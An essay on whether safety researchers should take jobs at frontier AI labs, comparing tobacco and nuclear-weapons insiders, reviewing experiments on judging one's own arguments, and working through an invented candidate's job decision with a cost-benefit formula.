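Gusterson also saw how working at the laboratory shaped people's beliefs. New recruits gradually learned its secrets and its sense of humour, and came to feel at home there. Each successful nuclear test made the scientists more confident that they could control the weapons. This confidence was partly justified, since they understood the physics better than their critics did. But a test in Nevada could not show whether deterrence would hold for another fifty years. AI researchers who spend every day with a model that usually behaves well could likewise feel safer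 than the evidence warrants.

### What made the difference

Three features separate these cases fairly well: whether the safety work served the employer's main aim, whether outsiders could check it, and whether it helped sell the product.

| Safety work | Served the employer's main aim? | Could outsiders check it? | Helped to sell the product? | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liggett's palladium cigarette | No, it implied that other cigarettes were deadly | Not until lawsuits opened the files | It might have, for Liggett | None, because Liggett never sold it |
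| Wigand's safer cigarette | No, for the same reason | No | Untried | None until he became a whistleblower |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Yes | Only with a misleading test | Yes | No benefit, and possibly some harm |
| Pouches and heated tobacco | Yes, once smokers wanted them | Increasingly | Yes | Probably a reduction where smokers switch |
| Safer nuclear weapons | Partly, but it cost money and could delay a launch | Hardly, because of secrecy | No | Probably a lower risk of a catastrophic accident |

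Managers most readily adopted work that helped sell the product, but such work did not always improve safety. Low-tar cigarettes and nicotine pouches both sold well, but the pouches are much safer. Independent researchers could measure what a pouch contains and what happens to smokers who switch, whereas for decades people judged light cigarettes largely by smoking-machine tests. An insider whose work also improves the product can expect her managers to like it, so she can learn little from their approval about whether it makes anyone safer.

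Insiders whose work did not help sell the product needed outside allies. Peurifoy had a senator and a newspaper, and Wigand had the FDA and the state attorneys general. Mold had no such ally, and his cigarette stayed in the laboratory. Karnofsky's cheap safeguards may not need outside support, but a proposal to delay a profitable model probably would. A safety researcher who expects to make such a proposal should know before she joins whether she could lawfully tell a regulator or an outside reviewer about it if her managers refused.

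These patterns come from very few cases, which are not a random sample. The public knows about XA because lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to hand over its files. It knows about Peurifoy largely because Eric Schlosser told his story in *Command and Control* and because a colleague's history survived long enough to be declassified. An engineer who argued for a safer design in 1965 and lost may have left no record. The same may be true of a chemist who quietly talked a cigarette company out of a poisonous additive. The available evidence doesn't show whether two people or two hundred tried what Peurifoy did, so such efforts may often work or hardly ever work.

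A tester can use these cases to reject the claim that insiders never achieve anything and the claim that a good scientist with good intentions always will, but not to estimate an AI researcher's chances. Tobacco companies also had a particular reason to fear safety work, since admitting that one cigarette was safer meant admitting that the others killed people. Frontier labs already say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, so adding a safeguard is less of an admission of guilt for them.

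This is a real difference between Amodei and the cigarette executives. Another is that he has asked for regulation. Givelber quotes a training talk in which an R.J. Reynolds lawyer taught the company's marketers to avoid any claim that might bring cigarettes under FDA regulation. Amodei said on *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

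Openness would have prevented much of what Judge Kessler condemned, but not the 1966 mistake about low-tar cigarettes. Health officials had the smoking machine's figures and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Evidence about the people who smoked these cigarettes finally corrected that conclusion. A safety researcher who wants to avoid repeating the mistake should ask what her safeguards do once millions of people are using the model, and whether anyone outside the company can find out.

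## Whether imagining another speaker improves judgement: the experiments

The symmetry test is supposed to stop people from going easy on their own arguments, and psychologists have run experiments that bear on whether it does. The experiments mostly used logic puzzles, tedious chores and political proposals, so applying the results to somebody choosing a job takes some care.

### Judging your own argument without knowing it

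*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that people are stricter with an argument when they think somebody else made it. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. Then they saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers showed each participant her own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told her that she had given a different answer.

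When the researchers described the trick afterwards, about half the participants said they had noticed it. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own explanation. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

The second experiment also asked people for a quick answer first and then for an argument to support it, so it shows how they treated their arguments while making them. These are the figures for the people who missed the trick:

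| What people were doing | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying their own quick answer (second experiment) | 20% | 24% |
| Judging their own argument as someone else's (first experiment) | 66% | 41% |
| Judging their own argument as someone else's (second experiment) | 69% | 43% |

When people justified their own answers, they dropped right ones about as often as wrong ones, so producing an argument did not help them spot mistakes. When they thought their own argument was a stranger's, they became much stricter and better at telling good arguments from bad. But more than 40% of the people whose answer was right rejected their own argument for it. An AI researcher with a sound reason to join a lab could likewise reject it if she imagined someone else giving it.

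In the first experiment the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%, but that rise overstates how useful the trick was. The researchers had presented the right answer as their own to everyone who had answered wrongly, so 59% would have ended up right if all the participants had kept the answer they were told was theirs without reading the explanation. The gap between the two columns is better evidence, because people who ignored the explanations would have rejected good and bad ones equally often. Even that gap may be partly due to the answers themselves, since a right answer is probably easier to stick with than a wrong one.

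Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The researchers left the people who spotted the trick out of the main results, and those people tended to have done well on the problems. Some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention, whereas an insider who has spent months thinking about her reasons for taking a job would recognise her own argument at once.

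The trick also changed two things at once, because people thought both that a stranger had written the argument and that it supported an answer they disagreed with. The disagreement alone may explain the result. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. This is consistent with the view of Trouche and colleagues, who think people are lax about any argument whose conclusion they already accept, including one somebody else has made.

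This affects which swaps are likely to work. If a researcher at Anthropic already thinks her friend at Google DeepMind is right to be there, imagining the friend making the insider argument may not make her any stricter. But she probably disagrees with a chemist who concludes he should stay at a cigarette company, so she will look hard for the flaw in his reasoning.

### Asking people to consider the opposite

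People can also be made stricter with themselves without deception. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave people with strong views on the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. They asked some participants to consider, as they read, whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Asking about the opposite result reduced bias more than telling people to be fair.

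In a second experiment, the task was to test an impression of someone's personality, and considering the opposite worked better there too. Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across the two experiments, but other researchers have found something similar in a different kind of judgement. People estimating a number tend to stay too close to any figure they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reduced anchoring by asking people to list reasons why the figure was inappropriate, and this worked on experts as well.

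The appeal to fairness probably failed because people who believe they are already being fair see nothing to change. The question about the opposite result gives them a specific task. It is nearly the same as Julia Galef's selective sceptic test, which therefore has direct experimental support. An insider who hears that a safety team persuaded its company to delay a release can ask whether she would trust an equally well-sourced story about a team that the company ignored.

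These participants knew that the opposite result was imaginary, and imagining it still helped them, which is encouraging for the symmetry test. But they imagined a different finding, not a different speaker as the test requires. The nearest equivalent for the insider argument would be to ask whether the person making it would accept the same amount of evidence for turning the job down.

### Whether people go easy on themselves

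The symmetry test is useful only if people judge their own conduct less strictly than other people's. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this in an experiment published in 2007. Each participant divided two tasks between herself and a stranger. One task took 10 minutes, and the other was a tedious 45 minutes of logic puzzles and mental rotation (Jones, 2011). Participants could let a random procedure decide, but about 88% gave themselves the easy task (Northeastern University, 2007). They rated the fairness of what they had done at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people who watched a stranger do the same thing rated it at about 3.

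Valdesolo and DeSteno then studied where the leniency came from. In their 2008 study, 85% of 42 people took the easy task and thought this was fair, while another 43 people who watched strangers do it thought it was unfair, according to Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*. People who had to hold a string of digits in memory while judging were as harsh on themselves as on others. DeSteno concluded that the leniency comes from deliberate justification, according to Northeastern University (2008).

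If so, thinking longer about one's own conduct can make the bias worse. Eric Schwitzgebel suggested in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008) that moral reflection sometimes improves people's behaviour and sometimes only strengthens their rationalisations. A researcher who thinks about her job offer for another month may just find better excuses for accepting it. Philosophers raise the same worry when they point out that a determined person can always find some difference between her own case and another.

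However, *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) did not reproduce the 2007 result when it repeated the experiment online with 610 participants instead of the original 76. The 2007 study had also sorted people into trivial groups, "overestimators" and "underestimators" of how often things happen, and found that they excused members of their own group as readily as themselves. The replication assigned these labels at random, and its participants mostly thought that members of the other group had acted as fairly as they had themselves. Only those who identified strongly with their group favoured it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*.

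The researchers then ran the experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans, who did judge members of the other party as less fair than members of their own, although the chores had nothing to do with politics. So the evidence for loyalty to a real group is better than the evidence that people favour themselves over any stranger. AI labs are real groups that compete, and their employees often identify with them. The rival swap is therefore more useful than it would seem from the 2007 experiment alone, because it exposes loyalty to an employer as well as leniency towards oneself.

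People also differ in how they judge themselves and others. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, in *Being good to look good*, found that among people who want a good reputation, those who describe themselves as more moral may be harsher on others than on themselves. Someone who publicly defends her job at a lab has a reputation to think about. But Weiss and Burgmer (2021), in *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships*, question how common moral hypocrisy is. "Hypercrisy" is the opposite, being too hard on oneself. A conscientious researcher with that habit might learn from a swap that she would not blame a friend for taking the job she feels guilty about.

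Research on imagined alternatives bears more directly on the premises of the insider argument. The psychologists Daniel Effron, Kai Epstude and Neal Roese argue that people protect the moral judgements they prefer by imagining suitable alternatives to what happened. After the 2020 election, many Republicans believed that the pandemic would have gone "a whole lot better" under Donald Trump, while Democrats believed it would have been a "whole lot worse" without Joe Biden. Neither side could check whether it was right. The insider's premise that "whoever took the job in my place would do less for safety" is also about an imagined alternative that no one can check, which makes it easy to believe.

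A swap doesn't remove this problem, because the tester has to imagine the other speaker's replacement too. She can picture her own replacement as an ambitious engineer who ignores safety and the rival researcher's as someone decent. The two arguments will then look different only because she made up different facts.

### When people dislike the speaker

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants liked it less when told that the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Psychologists call this tendency to think less of a proposal because it seems to come from an opponent reactive devaluation.

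When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's own dovish government, Jewish hawks thought it was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. Similarly, two employees of the same AI lab may trust its leaders to very different degrees. An opponent's reaction to a proposal matters as well as who wrote it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* reports that Israeli Jews rated a concession in the same conflict differently depending on whether a press report said the other side had accepted or rejected it.

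Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, found an even larger effect among American students with strong political views. He gave them a newspaper report about an invented welfare policy. One version of the policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other paid $250 and offered very little else. Some students read that Democrats overwhelmingly supported the policy, and others read that Republicans did.

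The students followed their party. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated a policy at 5.5 if Democrats supported it and 3.2 if Democrats opposed it, whichever policy they had read about. Conservatives gave 5.5 if Republicans supported the policy and 2.7 if Republicans opposed it. Yet the students said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government had influenced them most, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican least. Across the four studies, they thought that other people, especially their political opponents, would be swayed by party.

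So a tester who dislikes tobacco companies cannot tell by asking herself whether her dislike is why she rejects the chemist's argument. She will sincerely report that the argument was weak. In Cohen's last study, knowing a party's position changed what people assumed about the facts of the policy and the values at stake. The tester may similarly assume that the chemist's filter is a marketing gimmick without noticing that nobody told her so.

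These were 72 students chosen for their strong opinions. Party labels don't always have so much power. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments on American adults by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague. Factual details about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, though by how much depended on the issue. Making people think harder had no measurable effect. Lord and his colleagues likewise found that general encouragement did little. These results suggest that a tester should learn what the chemist does all day before she judges him, and should not expect much from trying to be open-minded.

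Making the chemist likeable may not help. In an experiment that one of its researchers describes in PsyPost's *Experiments show political affiliation trumps fair play in moral evaluations*, people played a game about dividing money and judged political opponents harshly even when those opponents had treated them well. People with only moderate views did the same.

Doctors can be suspicious of drug companies in a similar way. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors invented summaries of drug trials that varied in quality and in who had funded them. The 269 doctors who replied could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But they rated a trial as less rigorous if a drug company had funded it than if the summary named no funder. They were also about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health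 had funded an equally good one. The effect may be smaller elsewhere. A later randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions.

### When the speaker should matter

The doctors had reason to be suspicious. Trials that drug companies fund report favourable conclusions more often than other trials do, and documents from lawsuits have shown companies publishing favourable results selectively. A doctor reading a summary can't see the results that a company left out. People who distrust an enemy's peace plan can be defended in a similar way. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, it is reasonable to consider who supports it.

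In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner use probability theory to show how a source's reliability can be part of an argument's strength. For example, a listener might think there is a 50% chance that a safety team delayed a release. If a witness says it did, and would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, her estimate should rise to 90%. If a publicist says it did, and would say so 90% of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 50%.

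But the source should not affect every kind of argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) repeat a classic observation that a scoundrel's mathematical proof is as convincing to a competent audience as an honest person's. They expect people's respect for a speaker to affect how hard they try to follow his reasons, but not how they judge those reasons once they have made the effort. They report that when researchers gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source did not seem to matter. The paper they describe, *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* by Trouche, Shao and Mercier, reports that trust in the source did sometimes affect people in its four experiments, although their reaction times and performance on related problems suggested that it did not directly change how they evaluated the arguments.

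The insider argument contains both testimony and reasoning. The chemist's claim that "My filter removes most of the toxins" is testimony, and a listener may reasonably believe it less from a cigarette company's employee than from a university. Whether it follows that he may work there is a question of reasoning, and the answer should be the same whoever asks. Disliking the chemist leads to error when the tester has agreed to assume that the filter works but still marks him down for being the sort of person who would say so.

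### Source effects in language models

A person can't forget who wrote her argument, but she can give it to a language model without saying who wrote it. She can also give it to the model several times under different names, whereas a human judge would recognise the argument. This is a good way to test how the speaker's identity affects a model's judgement. Germani and Spitale (2025) did it on a large scale in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*.

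The researchers had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 sensitive topics, such as lockdowns and healthcare. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the researchers named no author. In others they attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model, sometimes the one doing the rating.

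When the researchers named no author, the models' average agreement with one another's statements was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its agreement fell by about 6% overall compared with when no author was named, and by about 24% on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to accept Beijing's position, so it was assessing whether the speaker ought to make the argument instead of assessing the argument itself.

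The models did not generally favour themselves. Three of the four agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it, and only OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more. There were exceptions on particular topics. For example, Mistral's model agreed more with statements about the origin of COVID-19 when told it had written them.

All four models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently. The ratings also measured agreement with opinions that had no correct answer, so they can show that a source changed a model's judgement but not which judgement was better. Still, a tester who wants a model's opinion of her insider argument has good reason to leave out her employer's name. If she wants to know whether the name matters, she can add it in a separate conversation and compare the answers.

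### What this means for the choice of speaker

Someone who runs a symmetry test on herself knows that she wrote the argument and that the other speaker is imaginary. In the logic experiments, the people who rejected their own arguments believed someone else had written them. Those experiments therefore show that people find more fault with their own arguments when they are fooled about who wrote them, but not that pretending has the same benefit. The death penalty experiment shows that pretending can help, but its participants imagined a different result rather than a different speaker. The case for deliberately imagining another speaker depends on combining the two findings, which is reasonable but unproven.

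The evidence suggests some differences between speakers. A neutral speaker, such as an engineer in an industry the tester has no feelings about, is the least likely to distort her judgement through dislike or loyalty. But if she doesn't object to the engineer's conclusion either, she may accept the argument without scrutiny, as she did when it was her own.

People will scrutinise a rival's argument more closely than their own, and some of that scrutiny will be unfair. A researcher at Anthropic who imagines a researcher at OpenAI making the argument may find six objections, two of which are just complaints about OpenAI, so her list of objections is more useful than her overall verdict. She can check whether each objection also applies to her own argument. For example, if she objects that the OpenAI researcher has no evidence that her managers listen to her, she can check whether she has such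 evidence about her own managers.

With a despised speaker, accepting the argument is more informative than rejecting it. The tester may reject the tobacco chemist's argument because it is bad or because she hates tobacco, and Cohen's results with students suggest that she won't be able to tell which. If she accepts it despite her dislike, she has better evidence that she finds the reasoning sound, unless she is accepting it merely to protect her own job. Cohen also found that policies got higher ratings when their supporters seemed to be acting against type, as when Republicans backed generous welfare. A chemist who admits that his company's products kill people might therefore get more credit than his argument deserves.

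### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether a deliberate swap works by changing the logic experiment slightly. Participants would again solve problems and explain their answers, then get their own explanations back, openly labelled as theirs. One group would simply reread the explanations, and another would be asked to be as unbiased as possible. The remaining groups would imagine that the explanations came from a stranger, a competitor or someone they despise. This version wouldn't depend on participants failing to notice a trick, so the researchers could include the attentive people whom the original experiments left out.

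One more group would show whether people judge an explanation more strictly because they think someone else wrote it or because that person seems to disagree with them. The researchers would tell the group's members, falsely, that a stranger had written their explanation, but would remind them truthfully of the answer they had given, so the stranger would seem to agree with them. If they still judged the explanation strictly, believing that someone else wrote an argument would be enough to make people examine it properly. If they became lax again, imagining another speaker would probably help only when the tester disagrees with that speaker.

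A swap should count as successful only if it widens the gap between how often people reject bad arguments and how often they reject good ones. If it raised both rejection rates by 20 percentage points, it would make people more negative without improving their judgement. In the original experiments, the gap was about 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement half that size, researchers would need roughly 500 people with a right answer and 500 with a wrong one in each of two comparison groups, or about 2,000 in all if each person judged one argument.

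Even a clear success would show only that imagining another speaker helps with logic problems, which have right answers and which nobody has built a career on. A second experiment could use real insiders whose results are known, such as Bob Peurifoy and the designers of low-tar cigarettes, with the names and industries disguised. Participants would read what each insider knew at the time and predict whether the work would reduce harm. The researchers would offer half of them a bonus for deciding to join the insider's project, which should tempt them to predict that it will succeed. Some of those offered the bonus would then imagine somebody else making the same case before they gave a final prediction. If this helps, their predictions should become more accurate and closer to those of the participants who were not offered one.

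## A worked example: one job offer put through the test

Suppose a researcher called Ruth has an offer from a frontier lab, Alder, to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. She would find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers. She thinks a rival lab, Birch, is reckless, and she has told friends not to work there. Ruth, both labs and all figures about them are invented.

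She begins by writing down her argument without any names:

> A company is building a product that could do serious harm, and others will build it if this company stops. My job would be to find its dangers before the public gets it. Managers act on much of what people in this job find. Whoever took the job in my place would achieve less, and my presence would add little harm. So I may take the job.

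Ruth's favourite sentence was "Alder takes safety seriously", and she has had to replace it with a claim about what managers do.

### Four speakers

Ruth gives the same words to three other people. One tests models at Birch, one is a chemist who tests new cigarettes for poisons, and one is an engineer who tests new aircraft for faults. The engineer is a control, because Ruth has no strong feelings about aviation and the experiments suggest that dislike and loyalty can both distort this kind of judgement. All four people look for dangers in somebody else's product, so she isn't comparing a tester with a designer.

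She asks two questions about each of them, and writes down her answers before she looks for any reason to treat them differently.

| Speaker | If the premises were true, would the job be right? | Does Ruth believe the premises? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, at Alder | Yes | Yes |
| The researcher at Birch | Yes | No, because managers there ignore safety staff |
| The tobacco chemist | No | No, because the company would use him to reassure smokers |
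| The aircraft engineer | Yes | Yes |

Once Ruth has agreed to suppose that the chemist's premises are true, reasoning that is good enough for the engineer ought to be good enough for him too. She asks herself why she refused and realises that she was picturing him in a cigarette advertisement. One of his premises is that his presence adds little harm, and she hadn't granted it. She changes her "No" to "Yes" but leaves the original answer legible.

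Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports the views of David Robinson, who oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and resigned in autumn 2026. He wants AI labs to have overlapping safeguards, as the aviation and nuclear industries do, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. Ruth may have approved of the engineer because of such safeguards. If he misses a crack, another inspector may find it, and if his managers ignore him, a regulator can ground the aircraft. So she imagines him at a manufacturer with no regulator, where managers can freely overrule him. She can't say whether he should work there until she knows how often they do.

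### The sums

Ruth now accepts the reasoning from all four speakers, and her remaining doubts are about how much good and harm each of them would do. She writes the two AI jobs as a sum:

> net benefit = a × s × (1 − r) − c − v

- **a** is the share of her proposals that managers would adopt.
- **s** is how much her proposals would reduce the risk if managers adopted them all.
- **r** is the share of that reduction that her replacement would achieve.
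- **c** is the risk she would add by speeding up AI development.
- **v** is the risk she would add by lending the company credibility.

One unit of risk could be a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, though the choice of unit doesn't change whether the answer is positive or negative. Ruth uses the same s, c and v for both labs. Alder has plenty of good applicants, so Ruth guesses the next one would achieve half as much as she would. Few safety researchers apply to Birch, so she guesses a replacement there would achieve a fifth as much.

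| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| s | 10 | 10 |
| r | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Benefit, a × s × (1 − r) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| c + v | 1.5 + 1 | 1.5 + 1 |
| Net benefit | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Value of a at which the job breaks even | 0.5 | about 0.31 |

These numbers support Ruth's original opinion of the two labs, but only because she thinks Alder adopts twice as many proposals as Birch. If Alder also adopted 30%, the net benefit of working there would be −1.0, which is worse than at Birch. At the same adoption rate, she would achieve 1.6 times as much at Birch, where good safety staff are scarcer. So Alder is better for her only if it adopts proposals more than 1.6 times as often as Birch.

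This is part of Carlsmith's worry about how much safety talent Anthropic takes, although he also sees benefits in having colleagues with the same focus. But Ruth should find out why so few people want the job at Birch. The forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* advises great caution about taking a job that no one else will do, especially if you don't understand why no one will. If Birch's safety staff left because managers ignored them, the low r and the low a have the same cause.

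The formula is strict in that it reduces Ruth's benefits to allow for a replacement but counts all of her harm, even though a replacement would also do some. If she reduced the harm in the same proportion, the net benefit would be +1.75 at Alder and +0.4 at Birch, so both jobs would pass. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* supports this reduction, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) the organisation later warned that people were misusing the idea to ignore harm they would do directly. It also thinks common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would do it. Ruth can reasonably use either version of the formula, provided she doesn't use the lenient one for herself and the strict one for the researcher at Birch.

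### Where the numbers come from

Ruth's guesses about replacements could be badly wrong. The post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new hire doesn't take anyone else's place. If Alder hires like this, r is 0 and the net benefit rises to +3.5. But the twentieth tester on a team will probably find fewer new dangers than the second did, in which case Ruth should also lower s.

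She has another reason to lower s. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that employees who make an important discovery about alignment may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company. If that applied to her testing methods, they would make only Alder's models safer. Halving s to 5 would lower her +0.5 to −1.0.

The value of c depends on what Ruth ends up doing. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles also try out for other roles, and if Alder moved her to product work, c would rise and s would fall. She has more control over v. Carlsmith published his reservations partly because he was concerned that people would read his move to Anthropic as a fuller endorsement than it was. If Ruth did the same and halved v, the net benefit would rise to +1.0 at Alder and +0.4 at Birch, so a researcher who was frank about Birch's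 faults might be right to work there.

The adoption rate is the only number that favours Alder over Birch, so it needs the best evidence. A company's own statements can be weak evidence, as in the case of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which 80,000 Hours describes. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

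More recent evidence about OpenAI is mixed. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’* (2026), the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after describing it as state of the art in software engineering and science. This suggests that safety staff can affect a launch. But within a week Robinson had published his reasons for resigning. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Someone deciding whether to work there could learn something from each event, but couldn't calculate an adoption rate from them.

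Alder's recruiter told Ruth that the company had adopted 12 of the testing team's last 20 proposals. Even if that is accurate, 20 is a small sample. If the proposals are independent and equally important, the figure is consistent with a true adoption rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and a net benefit anywhere from about −0.6 to +1.4. If Alder kept adopting 60%, Ruth would need to see about 100 proposals before she could be confident that the true rate was above the break-even point.

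### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out what Ruth would do if she turned Alder down. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR partly to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. If Ruth could achieve +0.8 at an outside evaluator and only +0.5 at Alder, she would have a reason to decline Alder's offer.

It also treats harm as cancelled out by an equal amount of benefit. 80,000 Hours suggested that benefits might need to be two to five times larger than harms that are only side effects, and at Alder they are only 1.2 times larger. To reach a ratio of two, Alder would have to adopt all of her proposals, whereas Birch would have to adopt about 63%. Ruth could answer that the usual objection is to harming some people to help others, and that here the same people face the risk and get the protection. That seems a fair answer, and the researcher at Birch can give it too.

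But those people haven't agreed to the arrangement. Jackson, writing about OpenAI's cancelled model, argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This objection would stand even if Alder adopted everything Ruth proposed, because its managers would still be deciding for everyone else. The aircraft engineer is in a better position, because passengers choose to fly and governments certify aircraft.

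Complicity is a separate problem. Alder would use Ruth's test results in the report it publishes to justify releasing a model. She would then have helped with a release she might think was wrong, even if Alder would have gone ahead without her and her name persuaded nobody. She may also have other duties, such as a promise to her current colleagues to finish a project. She could invent numbers for these concerns, but it is clearer to decide beforehand whether any of them rules out the job, and to ask the same about the other three speakers. If lack of consent rules out the job at Birch, it also rules out the job at Alder.

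### Asking someone else to make the swaps

Ruth chose all the numbers herself, and she wants the job. She based Alder's adoption rate on what its recruiter told her and Birch's on news stories about people who had resigned. 80,000 Hours says that most employees who praise their company are honest, but warns that companies tend to select people who believe in them. People who resign are also unrepresentative.

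She therefore asks her friend Owen, a physics teacher, to make the swaps for her. His income doesn't depend on any AI company, and he doesn't mind which lab she chooses. They agree on a procedure:

1. Ruth gives Owen her argument without names and everything she knows about the two labs, and says where she learned each fact.
2. Owen writes a page for each of the four speakers. He also writes extra pages for Alder and Birch in which he has exchanged some of the facts, such as their adoption rates.
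3. Ruth reads one page a day and writes down a verdict and her main reason. She gives each page back before they discuss it.
4. Ruth proposes differences that might justify her verdicts, and Owen checks them against the four conditions that a fair difference has to meet.
5. They choose an adoption rate below which she will decline, and only then ask Alder for its records.

Ruth recommends the job at Alder on both of its pages, including the one with Birch's 30% adoption rate. Both times, she gives the reason that managers act on what the testers find. Owen points out that this can't be why she approved of a lab where managers usually don't. She had recognised Alder from other details and filled in the rest from memory.

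Owen is an imperfect judge because he knows little about AI, may leave out a fact that matters, and might go easy on a friend. Ruth could ask a critic of the labs to check the pages before she sees them. Neither Owen nor the critic can tell her whether s is 10 or 5, since specialists disagree about that.

For step 5 they settle on 50%, the break-even rate for Alder. The recruiter then sends Ruth the list of 20 proposals. Alder adopted nine of the ten that were cheap, and three of the ten that would have delayed a release or cost a lot of money. Ruth had never asked how much each proposal would reduce the risk, although a is meant to multiply the whole reduction. She estimates that a proposal in the second group would reduce the risk three times as much as one in the first. If proposals in the first group count for one point each and those in the second for three, Alder has achieved 18 of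 a possible 40 points, or 45%, and the net benefit of her joining is −0.25.

Ruth turns Alder down, then writes to Birch and asks for its list. At Birch, a rate of about 31% would be enough to break even.
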